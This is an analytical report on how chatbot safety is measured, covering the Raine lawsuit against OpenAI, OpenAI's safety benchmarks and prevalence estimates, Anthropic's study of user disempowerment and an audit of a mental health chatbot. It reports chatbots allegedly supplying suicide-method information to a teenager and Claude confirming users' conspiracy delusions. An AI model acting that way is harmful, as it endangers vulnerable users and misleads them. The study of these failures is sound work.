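# Reporting chatbot safety when harm is concentrated in rare long conversations

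## What safety pass rates count, and what they can miss

Companies that offer AI chatbots test them for safety and publish some of the results, usually as a pass rate. This is the share of items that a grader finds acceptable, and in most tests each item is a single reply by the chatbot. But the most serious harms alleged against chatbots involve a small number of people who talked with one for weeks or months. Researchers, companies and litigants disagree about how much one can learn about such people from a pass rate. Most of the evidence concerns suicide, self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, and much of the argument goes back to a single death.

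Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began to confide in it that autumn, and was writing to it about suicide by December. Over the next few months, they allege, he would ask about methods and ChatGPT would answer, sometimes adding crisis resources, and it kept answering when he pressed for more. They say he was using it 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and that he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day by the end. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores each message for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never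 stopped a conversation.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in a court filing of 25 November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. They also attributed any harm to his "misuse" of the product and said the terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. The case has since joined similar cases in a single California proceeding. In August 2026 the judge was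 still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so both accounts are still the parties' claims.

Both accounts could be true. A chat history this long could contain a hundred replies that direct the boy toward help as well as the replies his parents describe. If each reply were graded separately, most of the hundred would presumably pass.

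On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, a user who brings up suicidal intent for the first time is given a hotline, as the company wants, but hundreds of messages later ChatGPT could give the same person an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said it was looking for ways to carry this protection over between chats, so that a person who expresses suicidal intent and later opens a new conversation still gets an appropriate response.

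That is a significant admission for a company to make, but OpenAI's statement doesn't estimate how long a conversation must run before the safeguards weaken, how much they weaken, or how many users have conversations that long. It does say that GPT-5, which had just become ChatGPT's default model, reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with the earlier GPT-4o. This reduction is relative to the earlier rate, so a 25% cut could mean a drop from 40% to 30% or from 0.4% to 0.3%. The figure also measures responses rather than whole conversations, so a reader cannot tell whether safety improved in the long conversations that OpenAI had just described as the weak point.

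### How a pass rate is made

To calculate a safety pass rate, testers choose a set of conversations, or opening messages, to put to the chatbot, and the chatbot generates replies. A grader marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the testers divide the number of acceptable replies by the number graded. If 960 out of 1,000 replies are acceptable, the pass rate is 96%. Nearly all the interesting questions about a pass rate concern how the conversations are chosen and how the replies are generated and graded.

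What a pass rate means depends largely on which conversations are tested. Almost any modern chatbot would get a near-perfect score on a set full of recipe requests and spreadsheet questions. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model's release), OpenAI explains that it built its tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. A 90% pass rate on such a set therefore doesn't imply that one in ten real replies is unsafe. To estimate a real-world failure rate from it, one would also need to know how often cases like these come up.

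Testers can generate the chatbot's replies in two ways. They can give it a finished exchange and have it write only the next reply. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI uses, allows for several turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and grades the model's response with a rubric written for each example. Testers can also use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person and answers whatever the chatbot writes. This difference matters for long conversations because the chatbot's own earlier replies become part of the exchange, so a small concession early on can affect what follows. OpenAI now does both. The contents of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) list "challenging prompts" under one heading and mental health tests with adversarial simulated users under another. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026)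 announced further methods for simulating extended conversations about mental health.

A pass rate also depends on the standard the grader applies. The grader may be a person, though at this scale it is often another language model. In the GPT-5 addendum, a reply passes OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure if it contains nothing that the company's policies disallow when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A reply can meet this minimum standard without doing the user any good, or while agreeing a little too warmly with something the user ought to doubt.

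All of this describes an offline test, which testers run on prepared or simulated conversations outside real use. OpenAI lists offline evaluations among the checks a new model goes through before release. An online measurement uses real users' conversations to estimate how often something happens. The result is usually a prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in a stated period that show, say, signs of suicidal planning or a faulty reply. An offline test can catch a fault before anyone encounters it, but cannot show how many people would have encountered it. An online measurement can estimate how many people encountered a fault, but generally only after it has reached them.

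### Replies, conversations and users

Testers can count replies, conversations or users, and the same events give different rates depending on which they count. A reply is one message from the chatbot. A conversation is one continuous thread of turns, and a user may have many conversations over weeks or months.

Suppose that 100 people each hold ten conversations of ten replies, for 10,000 replies in all, and that 100 of those replies are unsafe. The pass rate per reply is 99%. If each person receives one unsafe reply, the failures affect 10% of conversations and every user. If one person receives all 100, so that every reply in their ten conversations is unsafe, the failures affect 1% of conversations and 1% of users. Because the pass rate is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart, although they call for different remedies and most people would judge them differently.

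Long conversations make the difficulty worse because most of their many replies will be harmless. A thread of 200 replies in which one supplies dangerous instructions has a pass rate of 99.5%, though that reply may be the only one that matters to the user. At the 650 messages a day in the Raines' figures, Adam and ChatGPT would have exchanged about 4,500 a week. Adam would have written roughly half of those, so 20-odd flagged messages would be about 1% of what he wrote in a week. The comparison is rough, since the busiest days may not have been typical and the flags marked his messages rather than faulty replies. Still, even in a case that ended in a death, the great majority of messages may have looked unremarkable individually.

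A conversation can also harm the user even if a grader would pass every reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes, from a clinical perspective, people who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also names compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop when nothing in the text is overtly unsafe. Each reply validates the user slightly, and the validation adds up. Tests that grade the final message cannot show where the drift began, and short tests may end before it becomes visible. According to Morrin, newer multi-turn methods tend to use five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges.

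Missing context also causes errors. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signals of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Even a competent grader cannot connect these signals when seeing only one item at a time.

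*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the Raines' charge that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely through "isolated, one-off prompts". The Raines cite later OpenAI documents that report a perfect score on self-harm instructions with single prompts, but 73.5% with multi-turn dialogues. If those figures are right, the choice of test made a large difference to how safe the model appeared. The multi-turn set may also have contained harder cases, so the figures do not show that length was the reason.

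### Three views of what to report

One view is that companies should report pass rates on deliberately hard tests, since these expose faults before release and make it possible to compare one model with the next. OpenAI used such evidence in September 2026, when it said GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from real use and some from testers trying to provoke failures.

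A second view is that the frequency of failures in real use should come first, because the public can't learn it from a score on hand-picked cases. OpenAI has also moved some way towards this. In October 2025 it published estimates of how much an update had reduced the rate of faulty responses.

The third view is that safety should be measured by conversation and by user, and that a report should include the worst outcomes as well as the average. Morrin argues for evaluating the whole dialogue, and also for following what happens to the person afterwards, because a transcript is a poor guide to anyone's state of mind.

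Few people hold only one of these views, and a company could in principle publish all three kinds of figure. People disagree about which kind should be the basis for a claim that a product is safe, and the answer depends on five questions.

- **What per-reply rates imply.** If 999 replies in 1,000 pass, how many conversations or users will meet a failure? The answer depends on whether failures strike at random or cluster.
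- **Whether length matters.** OpenAI's statement of August 2025 concerned its models at that time. Later models may hold up better, and a long conversation also offers more chances to fail even if the safeguards never weaken.
- **How concentrated harm is.** If a few users account for most of it, an average over everyone describes almost nobody's experience.
- **Whether anyone can measure rare failures.** ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a failure that reached one user in a million would reach about 900 people a week. A random sample of 10,000 users would very probably contain none of them.
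- **Whether public claims mislead.** A pass rate can be accurate and still leave a parent with a false idea of the risk, and eight state attorneys general have now sued OpenAI over its assurances of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report.

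## The case for pass rates on deliberately hard tests

OpenAI uses hard tests because dangerous conversations are rare. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer who read 10,000 messages at random would expect to find one, and ChatGPT's reply to it might well be fine. That is far too little evidence to show whether a new model is better than the old one or what still needs fixing. So OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong.

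Deliberately hard tests can detect an improvement with far fewer graded replies. Suppose a model gives a bad reply once in 10,000 messages and its successor halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need to grade about 470,000 randomly chosen replies from each model. If they instead use cases on which the old model fails 30% of the time and the new one 15%, they need about 120 replies from each. They can run a test that small on every version of a model during training, before release.

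The saving depends on the assumption that if a model fails half as often on the hard cases, it will also fail roughly half as often in ordinary use. Much of the disagreement about hard tests is about whether this is true.

OpenAI tries new models on some real users before a full launch. But the results have "wide error bars", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), because the trials are small and bad replies in sensitive situations are rare. If a company must decide within days whether to release a model, a hard offline test may be the only safety measurement precise enough to help.

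### How the Production Benchmarks work

OpenAI's main hard tests are its Production Benchmarks. It introduced them because its models were scoring so well on its older "Standard" tests that the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

OpenAI builds the new tests from cases in real ChatGPT conversations that its existing models handled badly. It groups the cases by policy area, such as self-harm, extremism or sexual content. On sensitive topics, OpenAI says, the test conversations are typically very long, and the chatbot's earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. OpenAI gives the whole conversation to the model being tested, which writes the next reply. Another language model checks that reply against the relevant policy. The score, which OpenAI called "not_unsafe" until recently, is the share of replies that don't break the policy. OpenAI also runs earlier models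 on the same cases and publishes the scores side by side.

OpenAI has published an example of the behaviour it trains for, which gives an idea of what such a test requires. After many messages, a user writes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. In the reply OpenAI wants, ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. A test conversation might already include pages of the chatbot agreeing that the planes were following the user, so the model under test would have to contradict what look like its own earlier words.

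The best-known results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), which introduced one set of cases on mental health and another on emotional reliance. The share of acceptable replies on mental health rose from 0.273 for ChatGPT's default model of 15 August to 0.926 for the updated model of 3 October. On emotional reliance it rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Scores on the existing self-harm sets rose less, from 0.874 to 0.933 where users expressed intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 where they wanted instructions.

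These are very large gains for seven weeks' work, but part of such a jump can come from the choice of cases. If two models each fail on 1% of conversations, but on different ones, then on a test made up of the first model's failures, the first will score 0% and the second about 99%, although neither is safer. OpenAI built its sets around cases that its existing models got wrong, and it says the low initial scores reflect this. The August model therefore probably started at a disadvantage.

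Other evidence from the same release suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than the hard tests indicated. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and OpenAI reports that they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated from real traffic that faulty responses had fallen by 65% on mental health and by about 80% on emotional reliance since the August version. On the hard tests, the corresponding falls were 90% and 95%. The standard for a faulty response differed slightly between these measures, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap.

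The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. An automated grader's scores don't show this disagreement, because the grader applies one reading of the policy throughout. That makes the scores repeatable, which is necessary for comparing models, but reporting them to three decimal places overstates the precision of the underlying judgement.

### Grading every reply

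A fixed dialogue ends with the reply under test, so it can't show how the user would have answered or whether the new model would have let the conversation reach that point. OpenAI's newer "dynamic" tests address this with a simulated user that behaves realistically but tries to draw out failures. The conversation can therefore go differently for each model.

OpenAI also scores the two kinds of test differently. In a Production Benchmark, it grades only the last reply, so each conversation counts once. In the dynamic tests, it grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. A score of 0.90 therefore means that about one reply in ten violated policy, and the share of conversations with at least one violation could be much higher. OpenAI's description of evaluating "whether any assistant response violates policy" is easy to misread as meaning that one bad reply fails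 the whole conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update of 6 August, contains these scores for the dynamic tests:

| Share of replies that comply | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 0.996 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
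| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.965 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The share of bad replies on self-harm rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called a statistically significant regression.

On the Production Benchmark for self-harm, the same two models scored almost the same, 0.937 and 0.934. If OpenAI had run only the fixed dialogues, it would have had no warning. The two tests use different cases, so we can't be sure that the back-and-forth with a user caused the extra failures, but the difference in results is still a good reason to run both kinds of test. The episode also supports hard offline testing in general, because OpenAI found a possible fault in a model before the public had it, and published the evidence.

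OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and would investigate the disparity. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that a bad score does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI says a model's own behaviour should meet a "safety bar", but does not say what score would fall below it.

### Tests for teenagers, and a new name for the measure

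In the August card, OpenAI also published separate tests for users under 18 for the first time. These use difficult cases drawn from real conversations and apply stricter rules than the adult tests, for example on romantic roleplay and dieting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.971 on sexual content, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.872 on gore. Its lowest scores were 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and 0.808 on eating disorders, where the June model had scored 0.635.

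The last improvement, from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders, is hard to interpret. OpenAI says that the new models made gains in some categories, but also that it observed no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. If that includes eating disorders, the test set must be small, because a rise that large would normally be significant with more than about 50 cases per model. OpenAI does not print the number of cases or a margin of error beside the scores, either of which would have shown whether the rise was significant.

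A month later OpenAI renamed its main measure, which it had called "not_unsafe" through a string of releases, including its card for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, calls the measure the "safe completion rate" and defines it as the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break the company's safety policies. Including actions matters for models that can do things on a user's behalf, such as operate a connected service. For an ordinary chat, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. The new name is more flattering, though, because a reader could easily take "safe completion" to mean that the user got good help, whereas "not unsafe" made it fairly plain that a reply had only met a minimum standard.

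The Astra card also describes tests using conversations that reveal only as a whole, and not in any single message, that a user may be planning self-harm or violence. The older tests largely missed this problem. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of the new tests. It also says Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities.

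OpenAI has kept publishing the simulated-user tests. The main part of the Astra card has a table of them. The measure is now called "safe", but it is still the share of the chatbot's messages that comply. An appendix dated 22 September adds a table for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update of 7 October, also list the tests, along with a newer test called MentalHealthBench.

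OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it openly for others to use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says one reason for the benchmark is that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about the other conversations people have about their mental health. This criticism also applies to OpenAI's own earlier tests.

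### Comparing one card with another

Scores from successive cards don't always show whether ChatGPT has become safer over a year, because the way they are measured can change. Its mental health score was 0.273 in August 2025, 0.926 that October and 0.981 in August 2026. The first two figures are shares of final replies in fixed dialogues, but the third is a share of all replies to simulated users, so the rise from 0.926 to 0.981 is not evidence that ChatGPT became safer.

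Even scores with similar labels may not match. In October 2025, on the same day it published the self-harm scores of 0.933 and 0.890, OpenAI announced that the same model was 91% compliant on self-harm and suicide, up from 77%, in a test of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers generally should not compare a card's results with those from older cards.

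OpenAI partly makes up for this by running several earlier models on each new version of a test, which is why the table above can go back to GPT-5.3 Instant. But the comparisons don't go back far, and new models arrive quickly. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the Astra card, the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the October update, a further addendum for Luna listed on its *Deployment safety* page, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If each card compares a model mainly with its immediate predecessor, a series of small declines could go unnoticed because no single decline is large enough to count as significant.

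The self-harm result from August shows how the choice of baseline can matter. OpenAI says that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated-user tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than the model ChatGPT users had in June, so this improvement doesn't by itself show that Astra did better than the June model. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cheaper Sol line had apparently not caught up with the June model by late September.

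Hard tests become too easy as models improve, so keeping one set of cases forever would not solve the problem. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored near the maximum on them. It could instead run the old and new sets together for a few releases, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Readers could then see how much of a change in score came from the model and how much from the test.

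Outside testers can also compare models released over longer periods. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results for 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, all tested with simulated users in a mental health crisis. It found that newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes still struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing or roleplay about suicide. Outsiders could not have made this comparison from real traffic, because only the companies hold that data. But the test conversations were short. There were a little over a million messages in some 50,000 conversations, or about 20 messages each. By his parents' figures, Adam Raine and ChatGPT exchanged about 20 messages in under an hour on an average day near the end of his life.

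### Failures that hard tests leave out

Hard tests overstate how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply, but they may also miss some kinds of failure, because OpenAI can only build a test from a failure it has noticed. An excellent score is therefore good evidence that a company has fixed the faults it knew about, but much weaker evidence about faults it hasn't noticed.

Training can widen this gap. OpenAI says that its simulated-user tests have "enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so its developers evidently use the results to decide what to work on, which is a large part of the tests' purpose. But a model can improve on the tested situations without improving as much on similar untested ones. In its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), OpenAI guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use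 in training. Its description of the mental health tests mentions no similar precaution.

Another limitation is that OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model alone, without the filters and other system-level safeguards used in ChatGPT. It wants to check that the model behaves acceptably without them, which seems right, since any one safeguard may fail. But no ChatGPT user encounters the model in this form. In August, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on sexual content, down from 0.970 for the June model. OpenAI responded that a separate safeguard is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. If it works, the lower score overstates the risk to them.

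OpenAI has begun to test some of the safeguards together with the model. It ran Astra's under-18 tests with that age group's protections in place, and it repeated the tests of hidden intent with a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. This is an important step because the signs built up over months in the cases that prompted the dispute.

Some safeguards, however, operate outside the conversation, so grading replies cannot check them. On 18 August 2026, less than two weeks after publishing GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.987 on self-harm for under-18s, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated that October, covers more than 4,000 prompts its testers tried before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had advertised. But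 when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, they received no parental alerts.

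## The case for measuring how often failures occur in real use

The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers opened their own accounts and could show that ChatGPT's parental alerts failed. But only real users' conversations contain the information needed to count how many teenagers needed an alert that month and how many parents received one. A test can show how a chatbot can fail, but the harm it does depends on how often it fails and for how many people.

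Real users also write things that test authors would not think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who explained a private code of symbols and colours to Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Red, for instance, meant being about to self-harm. When the person later wrote only in the code, Slingshot's separate risk detector did not trigger, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

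Users' habits can also shift when a new model reaches them, and OpenAI mentioned this in November 2025 as a strength of online measurement.

### Estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and what share of messages do:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
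|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI cautioned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improve. It also said the categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. If the rates still held in February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

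The two suicide figures use different definitions. The figure for users includes only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without any plan. The share of users who expressed any suicidal thoughts was therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI did not publish it.

The definitions of emotional attachment do seem to match, so a rough comparison is possible. If the affected users write about as many messages as everyone else, one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they write five times as many, only one in 25 does. Either way, most of their messages would look ordinary to someone reading them one at a time.

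All six figures describe the users' state. They don't show how well ChatGPT responded or that it caused the distress. As OpenAI points out, some people in any large population have these symptoms. A rise in the figures could mean that ChatGPT was making more people ill, or that more people who were already ill had started confiding in it.

OpenAI measured failures in real use but published only relative reductions. It estimated that the October update cut faulty replies by 65% on suicide and self-harm, the same reduction as on mental health. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 1.35 million people received one reply that mattered. If 20% of those replies were faulty before the update, a 65% reduction would leave about 95,000 people a week with a faulty reply. If 2% were faulty, it would leave about 9,500. OpenAI also counted as faulty any reply that did not "fully comply" with its desired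 behaviour, so some of the faults may have been minor.

### How often Claude may distort a user's judgement

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures that come closer to measuring the chatbot's part in the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on disempowerment potential, the researchers' term for the potential that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values.

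According to Anthropic, severe distortion of a user's beliefs about reality occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

A severe rating for reality distortion means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them, and Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about everyday coincidences. These conversations typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Reality distortion grew worse as the conversation went on in most of the groups that Sharma and colleagues examined for it.

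The rate of 1 in 1,300 (0.077%) is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, and comparing the two doesn't show which chatbot is safer. The first is the share of conversations in which Claude said something that could mislead, while OpenAI's is the share of weekly users who seemed unwell.

The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which might make harm more likely but are not harms themselves. They found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe the factor, the more often Claude's replies had the potential to disempower the user. The data can't show how much of this pattern comes from Claude treating vulnerable people worse and how much from vulnerable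 people asking for riskier things.

An overall rate also depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. About 8% of Claude's conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, Claude's overall rate would fall, but conversations about relationships would be no safer. A company that reports an overall rate should therefore at least break it down by topic.

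The word "potential" matters because most of these users may have come to no harm. In a separate search, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

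To look for a trend, the researchers had to use different data, since Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They took more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or they may have complained less about basic errors, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. If Anthropic graded a random sample of conversations every month and kept the results, it could at least rule out changes in who leaves ratings as an explanation for a trend.

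The study is also limited by counting conversations rather than people, which matters a great deal for the gravest cases. One person who had 40 worrying conversations in the week would look the same as 40 people who had one each. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time, and it suggests studying users as well.

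### An audit of a mental health chatbot

The Ash study is a more direct attempt to count failures in real use and compare them with test results. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot should offer crisis resources, and a separate detector reads the user's messages and can display a banner with the same information. The researchers wanted to know how often both failed.

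They had a language model read every conversation four times and flag possible suicide or self-harm risk. It flagged 800 conversations, of which the detector had already caught 456. Clinical psychologists read the remaining 344 and found that 80 did contain a risk. In 77 of the 80, Ash had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent:

- One user wrote only the letters "SH" in the last message of a session, which the psychologists took to mean self-harm.
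- In another conversation, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone, but gave no hotline number.
- In the last, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any crisis service. The user later left a comment thanking it.

Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%. But most of the 20,000 had nothing to do with self-harm, so Stamatis and colleagues use the 800 flagged conversations for their main figure, 0.38%. Many of those were false alarms. In the 80 cases where the detector missed a risk that the psychologists confirmed, Ash failed to offer crisis resources in 3, or nearly 4%. A company could truthfully publish any of these rates, even though they all come from the same three failures.

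The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because the psychologists never saw conversations that the language model had failed to flag. They also tightened the rule for review in December. The psychologists received a September conversation if the model flagged it in any of its four readings, but a December conversation needed three flags. All three failures came from September, and the stricter rule would tend to exclude the ambiguous cases in which both defences are most likely to fail. Finding no failures in December is therefore weak evidence that Ash had improved.

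Ash appeared to do much worse on published tests than in real use. When the researchers asked it 30 suicide-related questions 100 times each, it answered directly 11.3% of the time. It gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about self-harm and suicide, rising to 10% when the tester added that the answer was for a presentation. The initial rates were 8.4% for eating disorders and 9.9% for substance use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse than Ash on all of these measures. The researchers conclude that companies should rely less on fixed tests and more on continuous checks of real use.

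The comparison gives little support to that conclusion, though it may be right. Some of the suicide questions are harmless, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, and answering them directly isn't a failure. The researchers also tested the chatbot without its detector, whereas real users had both. Finally, most of the tests checked whether Ash gave dangerous information, while the audit checked whether crisis resources appeared. A conversation in which Ash gave a hotline number and then described a method of self-harm would have failed those tests and passed the audit.

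If both sides in the Raine case are right about what ChatGPT wrote, the audit would have counted many of Adam's conversations as successes. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether hotline text appears can mislead.

Four of the study's six authors, including the lead, work for Slingshot. They had the expertise and access to do the work, and they published enough detail for others to criticise it. Still, people with a stake in the product chose the definition of failure, and an outside auditor with the same transcripts might well have chosen a broader one.

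### When tests and real use disagree

OpenAI makes some of its online measurements during A/B tests, in which one group of users gets a new model while another keeps the old one. It compares how often the two models give undesired replies in sensitive situations. Since both groups use ChatGPT at the same time, a stressful month in the news should affect them about equally. After launch, OpenAI keeps measuring across many more conversations, and it may send sensitive conversations to a safer model if the results are bad.

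Results from A/B tests have contradicted the offline tests more than once. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test of emotional reliance but better in real use. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the hard mental health test and slightly better in real use, though that improvement was much less certain.

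The conflict in August 2026 was more serious because GPT-5.6 Sol's share of bad replies on self-harm had tripled with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase with real users. OpenAI did not explain the difference, and several explanations are plausible.

One difference is that OpenAI tested the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, but real users had them. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was already rerouting some sensitive conversations to safer models. If it was still doing so the following August, some of the replies in the online experiment may not have come from GPT-5.6 Sol.

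The earlier model's test score may also have been inflated. GPT-5.5 Instant's score had jumped between May and June. If part of that gain came from learning to handle the test's simulated users, real users would not have received the full benefit, so they would have lost less when the new model arrived.

More worryingly, failures may have increased, but in too few conversations to change the average much. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's replies about self-harm occur in conversations as difficult as the simulated ones, and that 1% of all its replies about self-harm are failures. If the failure rate in the difficult conversations rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, as it did in the test, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.07%. A small trial would almost certainly miss that increase, yet all the extra failures would affect people in the most difficult conversations.

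If other safeguards caught the bad replies, or if the June score was inflated, OpenAI was probably right to go ahead with the release. If the extra failures were hidden in the average, OpenAI exposed some of its most vulnerable users to a worse model. It could investigate by running the simulated users against the complete product and calculating the online failure rate separately for long or difficult conversations. It could also publish the size of the online experiment, since "we did not observe an increase" means little without that number.

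### The precedent of social media

The main safety measure at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also called prevalence. It is the share of views that went to content that breaks Meta's rules. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, staff label a sample of views and calculate what fraction showed such content. If a type of violation is too rare for the sample to contain enough examples, Meta gives only an upper limit.

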